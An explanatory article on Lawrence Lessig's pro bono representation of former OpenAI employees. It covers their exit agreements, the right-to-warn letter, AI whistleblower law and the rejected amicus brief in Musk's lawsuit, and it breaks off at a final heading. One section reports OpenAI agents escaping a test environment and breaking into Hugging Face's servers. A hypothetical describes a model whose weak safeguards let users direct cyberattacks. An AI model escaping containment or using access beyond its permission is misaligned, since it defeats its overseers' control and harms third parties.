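# Lawrence Lessig's pro bono legal work for former OpenAI employees

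## How did Lessig come to represent former OpenAI employees?

In the late spring of 2024, the American law professor Lawrence Lessig began representing former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, free of charge. They wanted to speak publicly about dangers they saw in the company's work, but worried about what OpenAI could do to them if they did. By mid-June he had fifteen such clients. In April 2025 he asked a federal judge to let twelve former employees weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

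Lessig teaches at Harvard Law School and founded Creative Commons, an organisation that campaigns for public access to copyrighted work. He had already represented Frances Haugen, a whistleblower who leaked internal Facebook documents about the harm the platform did. Much of what the public knows about the start of his OpenAI work comes from a June 2024 interview he gave to Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site.

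OpenAI had an unusual structure at the time, in which a nonprofit controlled a for-profit company that raised money from investors and capped their profits. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable work), benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to assist it instead. The for-profit arm did not become a public benefit corporation until 2025. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

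### The exit agreements

As at other start-ups, a large part of employees' pay at OpenAI was equity, a share in the company's value that they earned, or "vested", in stages. People in Silicon Valley tend to think of vested equity like salary already in the bank, but OpenAI did not treat it that way when people left. Vox, a news site that obtained hundreds of pages of the exit documents, published the key passages on 22 May 2024.

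Departing OpenAI employees received a separation letter and had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested units. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue over things that happened during the job. OpenAI's paperwork added a nondisclosure clause and a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Signatories could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, as the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

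Contracts normally require "consideration", something of value that each side gives the other. The only consideration OpenAI offered the employee was equity they had already earned.

OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer lapsed after seven days. When employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives resisted and reminded one of them that not signing could affect their equity. Most people signed. One man hired a lawyer and held out, and OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, the organised sales in which a private company lets holders sell their stakes. Without these sales, OpenAI equity is very hard to turn into money. The holding company's incorporation papers let OpenAI decide who could sell. They also let it cut the vested equity of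 anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

Daniel Kokotajlo made all this visible. He had spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting, and he resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build AGI responsibly. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said the paperwork and OpenAI's messages made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed the non-disparagement clause. About $1.7 million was at stake, roughly 85% of his family's net worth according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company later mattered more. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and left without signing. He was still not completely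 free to talk, because the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied.

OpenAI made concessions within a week of Piper's first story, published on 17 May. A spokesperson said that day that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it, that it should never have been there, and that he "did not know this was happening".

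Leaked documents then showed that Altman had signed the incorporation papers, with their clawback clauses, on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose signature was on the separation letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clauses, but OpenAI gave no direct answer when Vox asked how they could have got into the papers without his knowledge.

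OpenAI then promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. It told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had assumed he'd lost. The number of people released is uncertain. AIWI counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the exit papers. Many of the others may have received the same release letter without saying so publicly.

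### Lessig's offer

Kokotajlo said on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast, that Lessig offered his services pro bono after the Vox report and that he accepted. Other people were contacting Kokotajlo at the time, and he recommended Lessig to those who felt as he did. Lessig had ten clients when he wrote about the work for CNN in early June and fifteen when he spoke to Gazetteer SF a week later.

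Some of Lessig's clients had signed the open letter of 4 June 2024, in which current and former AI company staff asked for a right to warn the public, according to *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers*, a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024). Only eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI, so at least four of the fifteen clients had not signed. Beyond that, the group's membership is mostly guesswork. Lessig told Gazetteer SF, "I can't tell you the advice that I'm giving them."

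Lessig said he wanted his clients to have the freedom Kokotajlo was asking for, and he hoped OpenAI would simply grant it. If it didn't, he was looking at "every legal option", including legislation and a lawsuit against the company. AIWI's chronology lists no suit by his clients over the exit agreements. It does list a July 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, alleging that the company's agreements broke whistleblower law, but AIWI names neither the complainants nor a lawyer. Any negotiations between Lessig and OpenAI took place in private.

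### Is vested equity a wage?

Lessig told Gazetteer SF why he thought Kokotajlo was free to talk. He argued that vested equity counts as wages under California law. An employer cannot take back wages when someone leaves, he reasoned, so it cannot make paying them conditional on a new promise of silence. He called this "pretty clear" but named no statute, so the argument has to be checked against the relevant ones.

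California law solidly supports the part about conditions on wages. The state's Labor Code requires an employer to pay earned wages immediately to an employee it dismisses and within 72 hours to one who resigns (sections 201 and 202). Section 219 bars the two sides from avoiding those duties by contract. Section 206.5, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, forbids an employer to require a release of a claim to wages unless it has already paid them. Any such release is void, and demanding it is a misdemeanour. The law firm Seyfarth warns employers in *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), its guide to the state's employment law, that using a bonus or other deferred pay as leverage over a departing employee can backfire.

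Section 206.5 only partly fits OpenAI's paperwork, though. It bears directly on the general release, because anyone who signs one gives up wage claims along with all others, but it does not mention promises never to criticise the company. To strike down the silence clause, Lessig would have needed the broader rule in sections 201, 202 and 219. Under that rule, if the units are earned wages, OpenAI owes them when an employee leaves and cannot attach any condition.

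The best authority for Lessig is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), but it also shows the difficulty in his argument. David Schachter, a stockbroker, had chosen to take 5% of his pay in discounted company stock, which he would forfeit if he resigned within two years. He resigned early, lost 82 shares, and sued for the pay he had put into them. The court agreed that restricted stock is a wage but ruled against him, because an employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions, and he had not stayed long enough.

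The case looks helpful to OpenAI employees with vested units, because they had stayed long enough. But the court also said that the plan's own terms determine the conditions. OpenAI's incorporation papers contained the 60-day release clause, so the company could have argued that signing was one more condition, written in beforehand, and that nobody had fully earned the units until they signed. A decent reply is that the court described incentive pay as an inducement to "efficient and faithful service", and it is hard to see how a promise to stay silent after the job has ended induces any service. No court has had to decide which reading applies to OpenAI's units.

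A newer decision is worse for Lessig. On 8 April 2024, two months before his interview, the California Court of Appeal held in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* that stock options are not wages under the Labor Code. Gautam Shah had accepted lower pay at a gaming company in exchange for options, and lost them all when the company dismissed him. The Labor Code defines wages as "amounts" for labour. According to CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not “Wages” in California* (2024), the court reasoned that an option is a contractual right to buy shares of unpredictable future value, not an amount of money. The judges distinguished *Schachter* because it concerned restricted stock, according to the legal commentary *Court Of Appeal Holds Stock Options Are Not Wages*.

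Gazetteer SF paraphrased Lessig as saying that "vested options" are wages. Taken literally, that contradicts *Shah*. But the word "options" may be the reporter's, and Sherwood News reported that OpenAI staff received "profit participation units", a claim on a share of future profits, instead of restricted stock or options. These units fall somewhere between Schachter's stock and Shah's options. As with Schachter's stock, the holder of a vested unit already owns it and does not have to buy it. But its value depends on profits that may never arrive and on sales that OpenAI controls, and similar uncertainty counted against Shah.

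OpenAI would have had another defence. Despite section 206.5, California courts have enforced releases of wage claims where the two sides disagreed in good faith about whether the employer owed the wages. Seyfarth cites two such rulings, including the California Court of Appeal's *Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix, Inc.* (2009), in which the trial court had found a good-faith dispute over how the employer classified its staff. Because *Shah* was so recent, OpenAI could have argued that it doubted in good faith whether its units were wages.

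The argument was respectable but much less clear than Lessig made it sound. His clients did not depend on it entirely. Shah lost his wage claim but won under ordinary contract law. A jury awarded him more than $11.5 million for the lost options, the trial judge cut that to about $4.4 million, and the appeal court restored roughly $2.3 million. Former OpenAI staff could also have argued that a company breaches its contract by withholding vested units, or that a promise of silence is not binding when given in exchange for property they already owned. The forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* suggested another possible argument, based on a federal labour-board ruling against non-disparagement clauses in separation agreements, but cautioned that the ruling is about collective bargaining and might not apply.

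Winning on wages would not have released the clients from the confidentiality agreements they signed on joining, which OpenAI had not offered to lift, or guaranteed them a chance to sell their equity. Asked about tender offers in May 2024, OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price and that it did not "expect that to change". Former employees could take part when SoftBank bought shares that December, but Fortune (2024) reported that current employees would get preference if too many people wanted to sell.

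A lawsuit would also have been costly. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) observes that OpenAI's promises did not change the underlying law, and that the threat of a suit can keep people quiet even when the company would probably lose. In June 2024, Lessig said that all of his clients were worried about liability. When asked whether Kokotajlo had taken a risk by going on the podcast, he declined to say how large the risk was.

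## What is the right to warn, and how strong is the case for it?

The right to warn is the freedom of AI company staff to disclose serious risks without retaliation, even if nobody has broken a law. It takes its name from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, and the other six, including four current employees, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

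Kokotajlo is the only signatory whom Gazetteer SF identified as Lessig's client. It reported that all fifteen clients were former OpenAI employees. If so, at least eight of them did not sign the letter, since only seven of the signatories were former employees. The letter does not name Lessig as an author or adviser.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories pointed out that AI companies know a great deal about their systems that outsiders don't, including how well their safety measures work. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They also had financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could make up for that. OpenAI's control by a nonprofit was one such structure.

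That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it focuses on illegal conduct, and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried employees.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not ban criticism about risks by contract, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
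2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

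The last commitment is the most demanding for a company, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. Until such a process exists, staff should remain free to go to the public. The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and a company and a worried employee could easily disagree about both.

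Lessig told Gazetteer SF that his clients needed the freedom "to identify risks that are not being appropriately dealt with", given the potential threat from AI. On that account, the freedom covers only dangers a company is neglecting, not everything an employee finds alarming.

### A dangerous but lawful release

Suppose safety tests show that users could trick a new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks, which the testers expect would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, then releases the model. One of the testers wants to tell the government. Bullock and Arnold describe a similar case in which the company also publicly misrepresents its test results, and they find it highly uncertain that even this company has broken the law.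 Without the false statements, the release is even more likely to be lawful.

LawAI, a legal think tank, says in its guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that the most important existing protection is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It bars employers from retaliating against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or within the company. The tester has no violation to report, so the section does not apply. A court might still decide that firing the tester violated public policy, but LawAI warns that such rulings are hard to predict, even with a lawyer's help.

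California's AI safety law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, fills part of the gap by protecting some reports of danger. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Tens of millions of dollars falls far short of that, so the tester would need good reason to think the attacks could kill or injure more than 50 people, perhaps by cutting power to hospitals. The tester would also have to check whether their job counts, because late amendments narrowed who is eligible, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

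SB 53 can also help indirectly. It imposes safety-framework requirements on AI companies, so a release that violated them would now be unlawful. Section 1102.5 should protect the tester who reports the violation.

The tester would be best protected under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025. It covers any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The tester would only need to reasonably believe that such a failure had happened, and could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone in the company with authority to act.

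If the company fired the tester anyway, the tester could complain to the Labor Department, and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the tester into arbitration first. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, that the tester would have to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, not that it was the sole cause.

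Even this bill has a weakness that matters here, because the company did respond to the danger, though badly. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could argue that any response, however cosmetic, was appropriate, and they want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They are campaigning for a stronger bill, but they have a good point about the drafting. The federal law for government employees protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" regardless of how the employer reacted. Lessig's phrase about risks "not being appropriately dealt with" would create the same problem in a statute.

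The bill is not law. The Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced, and the tracking site Legisletter's page *S. 1792* (2026) showed no further action as of June 2026. That month two of the bill's sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Congress had enacted neither version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a separate bipartisan draft would override state AI laws for three years. That could put parts of SB 53 on hold.

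### Telling the government and telling the public

Section 1102.5 and the federal bill protect people who report to the government or inside the company. Neither would protect the tester for going to a newspaper, so both fall well short of what the signatories wanted. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, which is close to the condition in the 2024 letter.

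Trade secret law makes going public even riskier. Companies can sue employees who wrongfully disclose trade secrets, and prosecutors can charge them. LawAI explains that a 2016 federal law grants immunity for confidential disclosures to officials or lawyers, but only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law. The proposed federal bill might not fill this gap, because it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. If the tester gave an agency secret test results to show that a lawful release was dangerous, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful.

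Contracts are another obstacle. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking people to sign one. A federal audit office found in a March 2026 report, cited by Sayidali and colleagues, that sweeping agreements deter people who don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

Securities law is stricter. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule makes it a violation merely to impose an agreement that impedes people from reporting to the commission. According to LawAI, the OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in their 2024 complaint, arguing that the company's agreements made no exception for reports of securities violations. Existing law already gave staff a way to challenge part of OpenAI's agreements. But the rule protects reports about securities violations, so it would not help someone whose only concern was a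 dangerous model.

It is also unclear whether the federal bill would have protected Kokotajlo's equity. The bill bans discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment", which a court could read as covering a threat to cancel vested units. Sayidali and colleagues say a court could also decide that equity in a private company is too speculative to value, and they suggest adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation.

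### Objections

If a whistleblower law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee, as LawAI points out. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. The signatories did not claim a right to reveal trade secrets, but the freedom to publish other confidential information as a last resort is harder to defend. In the cyberattack example, the tester's best evidence is the trick that makes the model dangerous, which an attacker would also want to know.

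These objections are much weaker against a confidential report to the government. LawAI recommends a hotline or a designated office that can handle sensitive reports securely. The Senate bill does not create either, so the tester would have to work out which agency to approach.

OpenAI responded in 2024 that staff could already speak up. A spokesperson told Vox that current and former employees had forums such as leadership office hours and question sessions with the board (Samuel, 2024, *OpenAI insiders are demanding a “right to warn” the public*). Such forums may well fix ordinary mistakes, but they are less useful when the leadership has already heard the concern and decided to go ahead, because the employee is then appealing to the people who made the decision.

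False alarms are a more difficult problem. The federal bill would discourage some of them by requiring a reasonable belief in a specific danger. But Bullock and Arnold think it would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. The worst risk in the 2024 letter was that people could lose control of AI systems, which could lead to human extinction. A company could call that speculative, so the bill's requirement might also exclude the warning that mattered most to the signatories.

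Kokotajlo's appearance on the *Hard Fork* podcast showed how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a warning. The hosts pressed him for examples of recklessness at OpenAI, and he said his confidentiality obligations made it "tricky" to give details, according to Gazetteer SF. He also said people could see the dangers of AGI from public information. Listeners couldn't tell whether he was holding back serious evidence or had little to add. An official who could hear the details in confidence would be better able to find out.

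General warnings can still have an effect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. US lawmakers then called for new rules, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported. The speaker of New York's city council also asked him to testify on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). These responses show that politicians will listen to a former insider, but they don't show that he is right. The federal bill would offer little help to a witness like Coxon, because it lists Congress, regulators and law enforcement but not city councils.

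The case for protecting confidential reports to the government is strong. Companies would only have to refrain from punishing people who make them, not change their products or delay a release. Illinois already protects employees in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and federal law protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. Insiders are useful even in heavily regulated industries. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The case for publishing confidential information is weaker and depends mainly on whether staff have a trustworthy alternative.

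### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To investigate, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report in late August. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed access to data from only one week of the operation.

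In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information they had mishandled.

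The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). ABC News did not report that Lessig or any other lawyer was acting for them.

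Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle sensitive information, but it can also use that charge as a pretext. Gitau and colleagues propose that the law should presume retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. That would help in disputes about motive, but only for people who had made a protected report.

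Section 1102.5 and the federal bill probably would not protect what Korbak told METR, even if he was describing a crime, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI's management. Blumenthal's letter says that the agents' break-ins could be a federal crime, and an employee who took the same facts to a federal agency would have a much better claim under section 1102.5. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted staff to be free to approach an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and METR fits that description well. Under their principles, the dispute would be about whether Korbak had protected OpenAI's trade secrets.

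METR's own staff would have less protection than Korbak. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at outside evaluation organisations are neither employees nor contractors of the AI company they are testing, so the federal bill as written would not protect them from retaliation by that company.

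## What did the former employees' brief argue, and why did the court refuse it?

On 11 April 2025 Lessig asked a federal judge in California to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An amicus brief is a filing by someone who is not a party to a case, offered to help the court decide it. The twelve wanted the judge to let the lawsuit go ahead. Three weeks later she refused to accept the brief.

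### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's plan

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it more than $44 million. He sued in federal court in August 2024, alleging that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had won his donations by promising to run a charity and had then built a business. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, which later joined the suit. On 29 November, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), he asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked OpenAI's restructuring until the trial.

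OpenAI (2024) set out its restructuring plan on 27 December. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in the new company and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors putting in so much money wanted conventional equity.

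Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). She offered him a fast trial on his charitable trust claim, which alleged that OpenAI was diverting assets given for a charitable purpose to other uses. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, also a defendant, had asked her to dismiss the suit, and Lessig filed the former employees' brief while she was considering that request.

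### The twelve former employees

Four of the twelve, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and William Saunders, had signed the right-to-warn letter by name. The other eight were Todor Markov, Rosemary Campbell, Jeffrey Wu, Steven Adler, Girish Sastry, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo and Neil Chowdhury. The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. Goldman reported that most had worked in safety research, alignment research or policy. Kokotajlo was already Lessig's client in 2024, but it is not public whether any of the other eleven were.

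Lessig was the former employees' lead lawyer. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, disclosed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) that he had been local counsel on the brief (the lawyer who supports an out-of-state colleague in the court where the case is). He said he was not otherwise involved.

### Was nonprofit control part of the mission?

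Lessig argued that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was part of its mission, so giving up control would "fundamentally violate" that mission. He relied heavily on what OpenAI's leaders had said. Altman testified to the U.S. Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI capped the profits of investors and employees, and that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors", as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* recounts. The brief also described a late 2020 staff meeting where Altman stressed the importance of the nonprofit's oversight, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025).

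These statements are good evidence of what OpenAI led people to expect, but it is harder to show that they bound the company. OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which the judge quoted in March, give its purpose as funding AI research, development and distribution for the public's benefit. The passages she quoted do not mention control of a company, and OpenAI had no for-profit arm until 2019. OpenAI could therefore argue that control was only a means to its purpose, and that a nonprofit with a very valuable shareholding would serve that purpose just as well.

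Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, had already offered an answer in the amicus brief attached to its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). Under Delaware law, the people who run a charitable corporation have a special duty to protect its assets. Encode argued that control over the development of AGI is one of those assets. OpenAI had told investors that money might mean little after AGI, so Encode asked what price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up that control. The argument uses OpenAI's own words cleverly, but it only works on someone who takes OpenAI's predictions about AGI seriously.

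### Promises to recruits

The former employees also said that OpenAI had recruited them by pointing to its structure. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's leaders used nonprofit control to attract people worried about AI safety, and that some recruits turned down offers from competitors such as Google and Anthropic. Lessig wrote that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on OpenAI's commitments.

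The complaint seems fair, since people who chose OpenAI over another laboratory because a charity controlled it would not get what they chose. But the complaint was only loosely connected to the lawsuit, which was about promises to Musk. The emails that Gonzalez Rogers listed in her March ruling on the charitable trust claim all dated from 2015 to 2017. None of the twelve had worked at OpenAI before 2018, so they could not say first-hand what Altman had promised Musk in those years. They had also worked for pay, whereas Musk's claim concerned donations.

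### A race between two laboratories

The most specific part of the brief concerned a promise in the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Lessig argued that after the restructuring OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to this, because shareholders would want it to race ahead and perhaps cut corners on safety.

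Suppose a careful competitor has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and wants to spend six months of that time on safety tests. OpenAI is behind, with a 30% chance of getting there first. Under the Charter, OpenAI should give up its attempt and lend the competitor its researchers and computers. The competitor can then finish its tests without worrying that OpenAI will overtake it.

OpenAI's shareholders would see this very differently. Suppose winning would be worth $3 trillion to them and the leader would pay $100 billion for OpenAI's help. A 30% chance of winning is worth $900 billion on average, so stopping would cost them $800 billion. If skipping some safety tests raised OpenAI's chance to 40%, they would gain another $300 billion, while other people would bear most of the harm from an accident. The leader might see OpenAI speeding up and cut its own tests short.

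The profit cap, which ordinary shares don't have, made this temptation smaller. If it limited investors to $500 billion in total, a 30% chance of winning would be worth only $150 billion to them. They would still rather skip the tests and race than accept $100 billion, but they would gain only $50 billion by doing so. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly justifies the cap on the grounds that the company might otherwise have an incentive to risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

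A nonprofit board could stop competing to build AGI even if investors objected. The Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else build safe AGI, so the board could treat a competitor's success as its own. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh shareholders' interests. They could still decide to stop, but Encode pointed out that under Delaware law they owe the public no duty to pursue the company's public benefit. Encode also asked how such a company could legally help a competitor. Lessig's argument is easier to defend because he said only that nobody would have good reason to believe the promise.

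The promise was not very firm under nonprofit control either. OpenAI decided whether a competitor was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, and its board could have concluded that none qualified. The brief argues persuasively that nonprofit control made it possible for OpenAI to stop competing, but that control did not guarantee OpenAI would do so.

Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026, after OpenAI had restructured, its new statement of principles no longer included the promise. The former employees had feared roughly this, but investors may not have been the reason for the change. Altman wrote that month that the answer to AGI's "ring of power" was to share the technology widely so that nobody held the ring. Helping a single project reach AGI first does not fit easily with that view.

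### Todor Markov's declaration

Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added a three-page declaration. He said Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements that had first brought people to Lessig. He concluded that Altman was probably lying about other important things too, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. He called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff and did not really limit the company's growth.

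Altman's signature on the incorporation papers supports part of this, but not conclusively. The inference from the exit agreements to the Charter is even weaker, because a chief executive could mislead staff about one embarrassing policy and still believe in the company's mission.

Markov's view is also in tension with the brief. Lessig wanted to keep the nonprofit in control because that control gave the Charter some force. If the Charter had never restrained OpenAI, as Markov believed, the court would have had less to protect. The two positions can be reconciled, because a board with legal control could start to enforce promises that a chief executive never meant to keep. But nonprofit control would then matter mainly for what a future board might do with it.

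Markov had a financial reason to stay quiet. He told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also worked for a competitor, though he did not say he stood to gain from that. On X he wrote that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that he wanted the nonprofit to stay in control for the public's sake. The brief, however, supported Musk's side on the motions to dismiss, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

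### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not respond directly to what Markov said about Altman. It said its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and its mission would stay the same. It added that its for-profit arm would have the same structure as xAI and as Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked.

The first part of the reply missed the point, because Lessig had argued that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear, and OpenAI's December plan gave control of the business to the new company. The comparison with Anthropic is better, because it suggests that people who care about safety can accept working for a public benefit corporation. But Anthropic and xAI did not begin as charities, so they had no nonprofit control to give up.

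OpenAI's stronger argument was about money. It said it had to remove the nonprofit's control to attract investors, and that the nonprofit's stake would grow with the company and pay for its charitable work, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*. To secure a $40 billion funding round, OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025. A nonprofit in full control of a laboratory that had fallen far behind would have little influence over how anyone built AGI. In the two-laboratory example, though, more money would help OpenAI catch up without giving it any reason to stop.

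### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief on 1 May 2025 in a footnote to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. She did not say whether the assertions were true. In the same footnote, she rejected OpenAI's request to consider documents from an earlier state-court case because they did not help her either.

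A motion to dismiss leaves little room for new facts. The defendants argue that the claims would fail even if everything the plaintiff alleged were true, as Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* explains. Musk alleged that Altman had promised him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, so the judge assumed this was true when considering the motion. If twelve former employees reported that Altman had told them something similar, they would only be supporting what she already assumed.

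The twelve former employees' evidence also could not have saved claims that were legally defective. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims Musk had brought on OpenAI's behalf because he was no longer a member of the organisation and so lacked standing, the legal right to bring them. She dismissed his false advertising claim partly because he had helped write the public statements he was complaining about.

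The timing was even worse for the argument about nonprofit control, because Gonzalez Rogers had already refused to dismiss the charitable trust claim, the one closest to the brief. She did so on 4 March, more than five weeks before Lessig filed. In May she also let four other claims against OpenAI continue, including fraud and breach of an implied contract. The lawsuit's main claims therefore survived, as the former employees had wanted, without the help of their brief.

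### Why Encode's brief fared better

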